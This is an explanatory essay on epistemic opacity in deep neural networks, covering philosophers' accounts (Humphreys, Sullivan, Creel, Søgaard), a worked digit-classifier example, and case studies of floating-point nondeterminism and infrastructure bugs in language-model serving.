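# Epistemic opacity in deep neural networks: known design, unknown learned features

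## What a network's designer knows

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it, through several layers of simple arithmetic. People write the program, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers used in the arithmetic, called weights, by repeatedly adjusting them until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. The modeller, the person or team that designs, trains and tests the network, can describe the whole design and print every weight, but often cannot say which properties of the input the trained network relies on.

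Philosophers of science call this position epistemic opacity, a term from Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher of computer simulation. According to a March 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Humphreys noticed about thirty years ago that neural networks raised a question physicists had already met with Monte Carlo simulations. These simulations estimate a quantity by running many random trials. In practice, nobody could follow some of them from start to finish, but physicists used them anyway.

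### Humphreys's definition

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", which are roughly the elements that matter for trusting or explaining the result. The paper also defines a stronger notion, essential epistemic opacity, in which X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements.

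Both plain and essential opacity are relative to a knower. Plain opacity is also relative to a time, because people learn. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that a process may be opaque to someone at one time and transparent to the same person later. Essential opacity depends only on the knower's capacities, which San Pedro assumes stay constant, so a process that is essentially opaque to humans is opaque to them at every time. It matters in practice which kind of opacity trained networks have, because study and better tools can remove only the plain kind.

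What counts as relevant also varies. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a certain step to accept the theorem and another finds it too trivial to count. Greif adds, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, that people bring different interests to a model, and that there is often no common standard for which elements they ought to recognise. A neural network is transparent to someone who wants only to confirm that a computer did its sums correctly, since the weights and the formula are enough for that. Someone who wants to predict how the network will behave on an unfamiliar kind of input needs to know what it responds to, and may find it opaque.

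In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people involved. Even if this is right, one can still ask what a particular modeller does and does not know about a particular network, and answering that requires some knowledge of how networks work.

### Units, weights and training

The basic component of a network is the unit, which takes in several numbers and gives out one. It multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products, adds one further number b (the bias), and puts the total through a set function f, the activation function:

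output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A weight determines how strongly one unit acts on the next. Weights and biases together are the network's parameters, although people often call both "weights". When LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) reviewed the field in *Nature*, the most popular activation function was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a bend like the one ReLU has at zero, any stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

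A network's units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, the output layer gives the answer, and the units in between are called "hidden". The word refers only to their position, since anyone with the program and the weights can print the number a hidden unit produces.

Training usually begins from random weights. In the commonest form, supervised learning, the modeller supplies examples together with the correct answers, and a loss, which is a formula for how wrong an output is. For sorting images into classes a standard choice is cross-entropy. The program converts the network's scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly,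 and shifts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂loss/∂weight)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the modeller picks. Backpropagation computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output layer. In stochastic gradient descent, each update uses only a small batch of examples, which gives a noisy estimate of the right direction but takes little computation.

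Nothing in this procedure mentions edges, pen strokes or any other feature, a feature being a property of the input that the network represents and uses. The loss concerns outputs alone. Whatever features arise in the hidden layers arise because they helped to reduce it. (Textbooks also give the name "features" to the raw inputs, such as pixel values. Those are no mystery, since the modeller selected them.)

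A network with a low loss on its training examples may still do badly on new ones. The introduction to *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, compares this problem to a student who memorises practice questions and then does poorly in the real examination. This is called overfitting, and modellers check for it by testing the network on examples that were not used to adjust its weights. They also try to prevent it through regularisation, which means any change to training intended to improve performance on new data. One well-known form is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

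A network's weights change with every update during training. In the simple case, they are fixed once the model is deployed, so it applies the same function to every input. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, regard the training procedure as transparent because public repositories hold readable versions of it and students in introductory courses often implement backpropagation themselves. They regard the trained network as opaque because nobody can generally work out the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs, even though the weights can be inspected.

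### What the modeller chooses and what training decides

A small classifier of handwritten digits illustrates the division. Each image has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, so the network has 784 inputs. It has one hidden layer of 256 units and ten outputs, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit with the largest output. Dive into Deep Learning's *Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* builds a network of this shape in about a page of code. The textbook uses images of clothing, but they are the same size and also fall into ten classes, so switching to digits changes the data but not the network's design.

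| Element | What settles it | In the digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the input | The modeller | 784 brightness values in a single row |
| Training data | The modeller | Labelled images in ten classes |
| Architecture | The modeller | One hidden layer of 256 units, ten outputs |
| Activation function | The modeller | ReLU |
| Loss | The modeller | Cross-entropy |
| Optimiser (the rule for updating weights) | The modeller | Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.1, batches of 256 images, ten passes through the data |
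| Regulariser | The modeller | None |
| Weights and biases | Training | 203,530 numbers |
| Features | Training, by way of the weights | Unknown until somebody investigates |

Sullivan makes the same division in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, a philosophical study of what scientists can learn from such networks. In Sullivan's account, the modeller chooses the layers, the number of units in each, the activation functions, the input data, the training process and the regularisation. For LeCun and colleagues, the key aspect of deep learning is that the layers of features "are not designed by human engineers". The modeller influences these features, since a different architecture or set of images would lead to different weights, but does not specify them.

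The parameter count follows from the architecture alone. Each hidden unit has a weight for every pixel, which makes 784 × 256 = 200,704 weights, plus 256 biases. Each output has a weight for every hidden unit, which makes 256 × 10 = 2,560 more, plus 10 biases. The total is 203,530. This is tiny by the field's standards. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a typical system could have hundreds of millions of adjustable weights.

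### Reading the code and reading the weights

A reader of the code can learn everything in the upper rows of the table, and a careful one can also learn some things the modeller may not have thought about. For instance, the program first flattens each image into a row of 784 numbers, so nothing in it records which pixels are neighbours. The starting weights are random numbers close to zero, and the starting biases are exactly zero. The code is the same for a network that reads digits and one that recognises shirts, and the two networks differ only in the parameters learned in training.

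Anyone who has the weights as well as the code can calculate the network's answer to any image. They can look up the weight between a pixel and a hidden unit to see whether ink at that spot raises or lowers the unit's total. They can also arrange a hidden unit's 784 incoming weights in a 28 × 28 grid and view them as a picture.

Suppose the network mistakes a badly written 3 for an 8, and the modeller wants to know what in the image caused the error. The network may have a unit that responds to closed loops, and a smudge may have set it off. Or it may have nothing like a loop detector and rely on a scatter of dark and light patches that happens to separate most 3s from most 8s. The opacity of learned weights is the modeller's ignorance of which explanation is right. The code doesn't specify it, and a person can't simply look it up in the list of weights.

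A person could work through every step of the digit classifier's calculation and still not know whether the network detects loops. Classifying one image takes 203,264 multiplications, which someone doing one every ten seconds, without sleep, would finish in a little over three weeks. Humphreys called simulations essentially opaque because they involve computations too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. The digit classifier's calculation can be reproduced, though tediously, so its length is not the main obstacle to understanding it. Humphreys's paper contains a closer parallel, the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark about water. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass would yield a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Both cases lack a description at the right level, and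 more arithmetic does not by itself provide one.

The 3Blue1Brown lesson *Analyzing our neural network* examines a small digit classifier with two hidden layers of 16 units each and 13,002 parameters. Its designer chose this structure hoping that the first hidden layer would detect short edges and the second would combine them into parts of digits. The trained network classified about 96% of new images correctly, but when the designer drew the first layer's weights as pictures, they looked "almost random", with some loose blobs and hardly any of the expected edges. The network also confidently classified an image of pure noise as a 5.

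This is one small network that one person examined by eye, and pictures of first-layer weights cannot establish what the two hidden layers do together. Some networks do form the features their designers expect. LeCun and colleagues report that the first layer of a deep image network typically represents edges at particular positions and angles. Much of their review concerns convolutional networks, whose units each take input from a small patch of the image and share weights across positions, whereas nothing in 3Blue1Brown's training method used the fact that some pixels are adjacent. The same expectation can therefore hold for one design and fail for another, and 3Blue1Brown's author discovered the failure only by inspecting the weights after training. The network's 96% score did not reveal it, because a test score measures only how often the answers are right on images like those in the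 test set, and a network can arrive at right answers in many different ways.

The modeller usually has a second, more ordinary gap in knowledge. Someone who calls a library function to compute a gradient may not know how the library does it. Sullivan calls a step an implementation black box when its place in an algorithm is known but the way it is carried out is unknown or illegible. The modeller can look up how the library function works in its documentation or source code because another programmer wrote it, but no one wrote the digit classifier's features, and they have no documentation.

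### Opacity and secrecy

Both gaps differ from secrecy, in which somebody has the information and withholds it. The three are easy to confuse, partly because Humphreys's plain definition depends only on whether a person knows the relevant elements, not on why. Under that definition, a credit model is opaque to a bank customer whether the bank refuses to publish the model or the bank's own engineers cannot interpret it. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning distinguishes deliberate concealment from the difficulty of interpreting what an algorithm has learned. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies that difficulty as a variant of Humphreys's notion. The remedies also differ, because a regulator can order a company to disclose its data or its weights but not an interpretation that nobody has.

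Many developers of the largest networks disclose little about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) rated developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose networks on which other products depend, by how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and computing power were among the topics developers disclosed least about. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 41. It reports that six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about the model, which includes its size and architecture. Outsiders may therefore be unable to fill in even the upper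 rows of the table above.

Publishing the weights solves neither problem. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release theirs, but they scored 32 and 26 on the index because they withheld so much else. If they had fully disclosed their data, code and training records, an outside researcher would have the same numbers as the companies' own engineers and, like them, would still have to find the features the network learned.

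## Implementation black boxes in argument and in practice

A modeller may call a library function without knowing how it works. Sullivan argues that such gaps in knowledge are usually harmless. A scientist can use a program to understand some part of the world while knowing little about how the program carries out its steps. Sullivan starts with programs much simpler than a neural network.

### Factorials and coins

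The factorial of 7, written 7!, is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. Sullivan borrows two programs for computing factorials from a programming textbook. The recursive program computes the factorial of a number by multiplying that number by the factorial of the number below it. To find 7!, it postpones multiplying by 7 until it has 6!, postpones multiplying by 6 until it has 5!, and so on down to 1. Then it carries out the postponed multiplications, from 2 up to 7. The iterative program keeps a running product and a counter, both starting at 1. It multiplies the product by the counter, raises the counter by one, and repeats until the counter has passed 7.

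Both programs return 5,040, but they work differently. The recursive one builds up a list of unfinished multiplications, while the iterative one needs only its current product and counter. A programmer who wants to check the calculation partway through therefore has a reason to choose the iterative version. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials has no such reason and, in Sullivan's view, can explain a climate pattern without knowing which program the model contains.

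Likewise, at the next level down, someone can follow every line of the iterative program without knowing how the machine multiplies two numbers. Engineers deliberately build software this way so that someone working on one part does not need to know how the others work internally.

Sullivan's other example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing segregation. Two kinds of actor occupy squares on a grid, and some squares are empty. If more than 70% of an actor's neighbours are of the other kind, the actor moves to the nearest empty square. This continues until no actor needs to move. The grid ends up segregated even though each actor will stay where as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind.

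Schelling first designed the simulation for two types of coin on a checkerboard. Other researchers have since programmed it in many ways, and the lesson about segregation is the same in all of them. Someone can learn from the model without knowing which programming language it uses, or even whether it ran on a computer. Whether the model explains segregation in a real city depends on evidence about why people there move, which examining the program would not provide. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

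### Low, middle and highest levels

A black box can hide more or less of an algorithm. The lowest level covers details such as the multiplication routine or the programming language. Sullivan's middle level covers steps that change while the program runs. In Schelling's model, the position of the coins after one move affects which coin moves next, so the modeller cannot say in advance which coins will move or exactly where they will finish. This is a larger gap than not knowing how a machine multiplies, because it concerns the model's own process. Sullivan still considers it harmless here, because the explanation of segregation depends on the overall pattern, not on the path of any one coin. That remains true even if the program picks the next coin at random, which would make the final board impossible to predict.

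At the highest level, a person knows only the inputs and outputs. If a sealed machine turned mixed boards into segregated ones by an unknown rule, its user would learn nothing about whether people's preferences can cause segregation. Sullivan adds that background knowledge can lower the level of a box. A sealed machine that returns factorials is a mystery to someone who has never heard of factorials, but just another hidden sub-step to someone who has. The level of a box therefore depends on the person using it, as opacity does in Humphreys's definition.

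On Sullivan's account, neural networks contain implementation black boxes at more than one level. Calls to ready-made code for gradient descent or an activation function are basic ones, no more troublesome than the factorial routine. The boxes around the learned weights are "deeper still". The modeller can neither predict which parts of the input will matter most nor interpret how training arrived at particular weights. But these boxes do not reach the highest level, because the modeller knows how the training and testing worked and has indirect ways to check what the network responds to.

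The claim that hidden code is harmless depends on its details not changing the program's high-level results. Sullivan writes that if low-level details did change the high-level results of Schelling's model, they would matter for explaining segregation, but they happen not to. Such details also matter, more obviously, when the question is about the program itself. Harmlessness therefore has to be established separately for each program, and a person who has never looked inside the box may not be well placed to establish it. For factorials it is easy, since whole numbers give the same product in whatever order a program multiplies them. Neural networks mostly use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of operations can change the result.

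### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The 16-bit format common in language models, bfloat16, has about this precision.

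Every unit in a network computes a sum, but its formula does not specify the order of addition, because the order makes no difference in exact arithmetic. Library developers choose the order, usually for speed. It is a low-level detail that a modeller would expect to be able to ignore.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, offer a direct test of that expectation. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program selects one and adds it to the input for the next step. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At temperature zero the program always selects the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time, but in practice the answers often differ.

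*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most networks, and the result was identical to the last bit each time. This counts against a common theory that outputs vary because GPUs work in parallel. A GPU divides a long sum among many cores, and if it added the partial results in whatever order the cores finished, the total could change from run to run. Some code does add them in that order, but the computation that turns a prompt into token probabilities typically does not.

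The actual cause is batching, in which a server collects requests from different users and processes them together. Each core can handle a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but with a small batch this would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and combines the results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. As a result, the answer to one person's question depends slightly on how busy the server is. The server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users can't see or control what others are sending.

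Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where they gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 had "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City". The company then replaced the operations that sum long lists of numbers with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

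A tiny rounding difference can have such a large effect because each token influences the ones after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through a smaller model, first one at a time and then under a load of six requests per second. Most pairs of answers matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. Rounding changes which token is chosen only when the top two are nearly tied, which is rare. But once one token differed, the model was continuing a different text, and for most requests almost no tokens matched before the next difference.

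### When the difference matters

Queens is part of New York City, so either version correctly tells a reader where Feynman was born. For that reader, the hidden order of addition matters as little as the choice between factorial programs. It matters more to someone measuring how good a model is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can significantly change a model's responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. An early rounding difference can change the rest of the working and affect the model's accuracy.

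Like batching, reusing stored work can change the order of addition. A server saves time by reusing work on the opening of a prompt, which alters how many tokens the software computes in one pass. The experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse with every request sent alone, so other users could not have had any influence. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. Anyone comparing two models on published scores could mistake a gap of that size for a difference between the models.

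The clearest violation of Sullivan's condition comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by producing answers and receiving rewards for good ones. Typically, one program generates the answers and another adjusts the weights, using the probability the model gave each token. If the two programs round differently, the adjustments are based on slightly wrong probabilities, which can make training fail. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for the mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs agreed bit for bit, and a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, likewise report a run that collapsed with ordinary software and stayed stable with matching arithmetic.

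Engineers can remove the variation, but it persists largely because removing it slows the system down. The first version of the Thinking Machines repair raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved component brought it down to 42. Gond and colleagues found that a single request needing a repeatable answer could slow down every other request in the batch. With 11 requests running, total output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415. Their method generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in a fixed order and goes back wherever the results differ. More than half of the requests never required going back. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had a system that took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes.

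### Training the same network twice

Rounding can affect results even more during training, because each update builds on the result of the last. For their 2020 paper *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues trained one image classifier 16 times on the same GPU with the same data, settings and library versions. They also fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's sequence of random choices, so all 16 runs had the same starting weights and the same planned order of examples. Even so, the trained networks' overall accuracies ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, and their accuracies on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%.

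The differences came from the libraries and the hardware. Parallel processes could deliver the training examples out of the planned order. Some libraries timed several methods for an operation at the start of a run and kept the fastest, which sometimes varied between runs. Rounding in parallel sums added more variation.

In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% of 901 researchers and practitioners were unaware of variation from this source or unsure whether it existed. Overlooking it could affect scientific claims. One paper had reported a 0.8% improvement over the same type of classifier, much less than the 2.9-point spread between supposedly identical runs. The libraries in the study are now old, so its figures are a poor guide to how large the variation is today or how many people know of it.

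*Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compares the variation caused by GPU arithmetic with the randomness that modellers introduce deliberately. It describes 50 training runs of an image network with one seed and 50 with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy in the same-seed runs was 74% of that in the different-seed runs. The paper concludes that GPU arithmetic accounts for most of the spread. This is too strong, because standard deviations from separate sources do not simply add up. Variances do add when the sources are independent, and the same-seed variance was about 55% of the different-seed variance, which is still a large share for a source of randomness that most modellers never chose.

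In 2022, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of seeds and software more carefully in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*. They trained some networks with fixed seeds and ordinary software, and others with varying seeds and software they had made fully repeatable. Overall accuracy hardly varied for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points under fixed seeds and ordinary software. Yet the networks made their mistakes on different pictures. Any two networks trained with fixed seeds and ordinary software gave different labels to 14.68% of the test images on average, compared with 14.89% when only the seeds varied.

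The hidden code is harmless here if one cares only about the overall ImageNet score, but not if one cares about a particular photograph or kind of photograph. In another experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, the standard deviation of accuracy for the least stable class was 23 times that of overall accuracy. On a set of celebrity faces, when seeds and software both varied, results were especially unstable for men and older people, groups with few positive examples in the training data.

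In the largest recent study, *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) carried out 18,600 training runs, 100 for each of 186 set-ups. They varied only the seed, so their results do not measure the effect of hidden code directly. They chose this design partly because earlier work had found that different sources of randomness have similar effects. In one such study, by Summers and Dinneen, changing a single weight by the smallest amount the machine could represent led to substantial differences in performance. If a rounding error acts like a change of seed, Coakley and Gundersen's distributions give some idea of the risk. Many were lopsided, and a good average did not guarantee a small spread. Forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers.

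Training can also be made repeatable, so that every run produces the same network, but this takes extra GPU time. Zhuang and colleagues found that the extra time ranged from about 1% for one network to more than six times the original amount for another on an older chip. Repeatability does not explain why one of the 16 classifiers recognised most camels and another missed most of them. The software caused the difference, but the features each network uses to recognise a camel depend on its weights.

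### Faults in the software that runs Claude

Ordinary bugs in hidden code can do more damage than rounding differences, which are not mistakes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes some of these bugs in unusual detail. In August and early September of that year, users of the company's Claude language models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping infrastructure faults.

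The earliest was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some requests for a model called Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected more than others because their later messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

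On August 25 a faulty configuration began to corrupt output on servers using TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. It occasionally caused tokens that did not belong in the answer to get a high probability. A person who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault involved a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Before choosing a token, Claude's software finds the most probable candidates and discards the rest. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. The model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster, so different steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

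In late August 2025, Anthropic released what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that its engineers didn't know about. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method occasionally gave quite wrong results with some batch sizes and model set-ups. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

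In this case, a low-level implementation detail, the compiler's choice of number format, helped to produce visibly worse answers. The company's tests did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often answered well despite an isolated error. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the problem looked like random deterioration. For several weeks, the people who ran the system could explain its behavior little better than someone unable to look inside it, even though they had all the code.

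### What a specification makes possible

They got out of that position because they knew what the code was supposed to do. It should have sent short requests to the servers for short requests, and its method for finding the most probable tokens should not have lost the most probable one. The engineers could also run the suspect token-finding code on an ordinary processor, where it gave correct results, and send the failing example to the compiler's developers. Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty configuration and switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency. None of these repairs required anyone to know which features Claude's weights encode.

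The specification for the rounding problem was less complete. A formula for a sum fixes its exact value but does not set the order of addition, so unlike the missing token, neither of the Feynman answers came from a wrong calculation. Thinking Machines had to add the requirement that the order must not depend on the batch. Engineers could then find the operations that broke this rule, rewrite them and check that the results matched bit for bit.

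A fault can be hard to find even when the intended behaviour is specified. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change meant to delete a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. The code instead deleted it at every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. But they knew what the code was supposed to do, so once they found the bug they could state exactly how the code's behaviour differed from what was intended.

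The same Anthropic report describes a different kind of problem. To make a new model less wordy, the company added a line to the instructions that Claude Code sends with every request, limiting text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. After users complained, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed that the added line lowered performance by 3% for two models, so they deleted it. The software had delivered the instruction exactly as written, so there was no faulty code to correct. The engineers had not known how the trained network would respond to the instruction, and they could not have learned this from any specification.

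## How philosophers distinguish learned weights from hidden code

Anthropic's engineers had a specification for their token-selection code, but nobody had written one for the parts of the trained network. Philosophers of science have proposed several overlapping sets of terms for the resulting ignorance, and they disagree about whether it is a new kind of ignorance or just more of the kind programmers have always had.

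### Creel's three forms of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel divides knowledge of a computer program into three parts. Functional transparency is knowing the program's algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data. Creel defines opacity as a lack of transparency.

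A person can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, understood their model well but lacked structural transparency. When they computed the model with two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Someone studying only the algorithm or the code could not detect that corruption.

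The digit classifier's modeller may lack both forms in ordinary ways, by not knowing a library function's code or the order in which a processor added the numbers in a sum.

Functional transparency needs more care because, as Creel notes, a learning system contains at least two algorithms. One is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights and is completely known to the modeller. The other is the procedure the trained network carries out. Someone with the weights could trace every unit's response to a new image and, in that sense, know how the code works. But according to Creel, they still wouldn't know why the network classified the image correctly, how much each unit contributed, or why another network might classify it differently. Creel concludes that trained networks lack functional transparency.

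Duede and Davey go further, holding that a trained network is opaque at the level of the algorithm and therefore at the level of structure. The disagreement depends on what counts as the algorithm. If the algorithm is the arithmetic, a page of code and a list of weights show how the computer carries it out. If it is a rule such as "two closed loops mean an 8", nobody can say how the code realises the rule until someone has found the rule.

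One of Creel's examples is hard to place in the scheme. Google researchers generated images that a network would classify as dumbbells, and many included forearms and biceps. They suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed something about the training photographs. But it also revealed part of what the network had learned to look for, which seems to be functional knowledge. Creel designed the three forms of transparency for computer programs in general, and they do not single out the opacity of learned weights.

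### How a network learned and what it learned

In 2022 Boge, another philosopher of science, proposed a distinction specifically for deep networks. How-opacity concerns how training changes the network's function in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what the network learned. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, reports that Boge also claims what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity and is unique to deep networks.

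The digit classifier makes the claim about reduction plausible, because two kinds of research on it could succeed or fail independently. One researcher could study how fast the loss falls and how far the weights move without asking whether the images show digits or shirts. Another could take the finished weights, with no record of the training, and test whether closing a gap in a 3 changes the answer to 8.

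Søgaard draws a similar distinction with more exact definitions. A network has training-opacity when experts cannot say, on inspection, how in general its parameters resulted from the training data. It has inference-opacity when they cannot say why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. Søgaard compares explanations of these two kinds to a doctor telling a patient that their symptoms are the same as those of earlier patients who had cancer, or pointing to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour. Likewise, a modeller might explain why a network misread a 3 by pointing to the training images that pushed the weights towards that answer, or to a smudge that looks like part of a loop.

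Søgaard uses a thought experiment to separate the two kinds of opacity. Random initialisation has a tiny but nonzero probability of giving an untrained network exactly the same weights as a trained one. The two networks would be equally hard to interpret, so inference-opacity cannot depend on how the weights came about.

### Søgaard's five candidate properties

Søgaard then asks what makes networks opaque. Other writers have blamed five properties. Networks are large, with very many parameters. They are continuous, computing with smoothly varying quantities instead of discrete symbols. They are nonlinear. They are instrumental, in the sense that their parameters have no defined meaning. And they are trained incrementally, on small batches of data one after another.

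To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard adds it to a small model that people already regard as transparent and asks whether the result is opaque. Removing the property from a network would be a poor test, because the network might stay opaque for another reason. The starting models are a decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, and Naive Bayes, a classifier that combines a separate probability for each input feature.

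Continuity and nonlinearity drop out quickly. Small Naive Bayes models are continuous, small decision trees are nonlinear, and people understand both. The ReLU function resembles a tax that starts above a certain income. Søgaard also chains two threshold rules together:

- f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, and x otherwise
- g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, and x otherwise

With a little work, a reader can see that g(x) is x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Most readers could not follow a long chain of such rules, but Søgaard attributes that difficulty to the chain's size.

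Søgaard makes a similar argument about instrumentality. Physicists multiply mass by velocity to get momentum, and mass is the product of volume and density. A hidden unit that combines two inputs is no more mysterious than mass. If it combines hundreds, people may lose track of what it stands for, but Søgaard again attributes this to the number of inputs.

Søgaard concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity in an otherwise transparent model, but not training-opacity. Suppose a Naive Bayes model judges film reviews by their words. For a short review, a person can say that eight positive words outweighed four negative ones. A long enough review contains more relevant words than anyone can hold in mind. The training remains easy to explain, however, because each probability in the model is a simple statistic that a person could compute from the data.

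Incrementality can make training opaque even when the trained network is easy to use and understand. In a network with only two weights, each weight may have changed thousands of times in response to batches in a random order that the program did not save, and nobody can then say how the weights got their values. Søgaard makes an exception for methods that learn step by step but reach the same result whatever the order of the examples, as one family of decision-tree algorithms does.

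On this account, the digit classifier has inference-opacity because of its 203,530 parameters, and training-opacity because of its many small updates. Ten passes through 60,000 training images in batches of 256 would take 2,350 updates. A complete record of the weights after each update would contain about 478 million numbers. The training history would then be available, but somebody would still have to summarise it.

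Søgaard's conclusion that each kind of opacity stems from only one property is stronger than the argument supports. Although the test can show that a property is sufficient by itself, it cannot rule out causes that nobody has proposed, and Søgaard admits having no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity. Properties might also cause opacity in combination, to which Søgaard replies that online random forests, large collections of decision trees, are also instrumental and incremental, yet people often call them transparent. Søgaard also found no example in the literature of a model that was both small and inference-opaque.

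Another difficulty in treating all large models alike is that a person can understand the individual terms of some but not others. A Naive Bayes model for black-and-white images of digits would have 7,840 probabilities, one for each pixel and digit, each giving how often that pixel is dark in images of that digit. A person might understand every one of these terms without being able to follow the whole calculation. With the neural digit classifier, the person does not know what even a single hidden unit's output stands for. The Naive Bayes score for a digit combines 784 pixels, as the hidden unit does, but we know what the score measures because the model's designer defined it. This counts against a possible reply from Søgaard, that the unit is obscure only because it combines so many pixels.

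### Humphreys on representations

Humphreys reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) make "representational opacity" one of their three central concepts in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*. (The co-author is Rafael Alvarado, not the Ramón Alvarado who wrote *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*.) Humphreys later applied the term to deep networks, in work that Ratti (2026) describes and criticises in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*.

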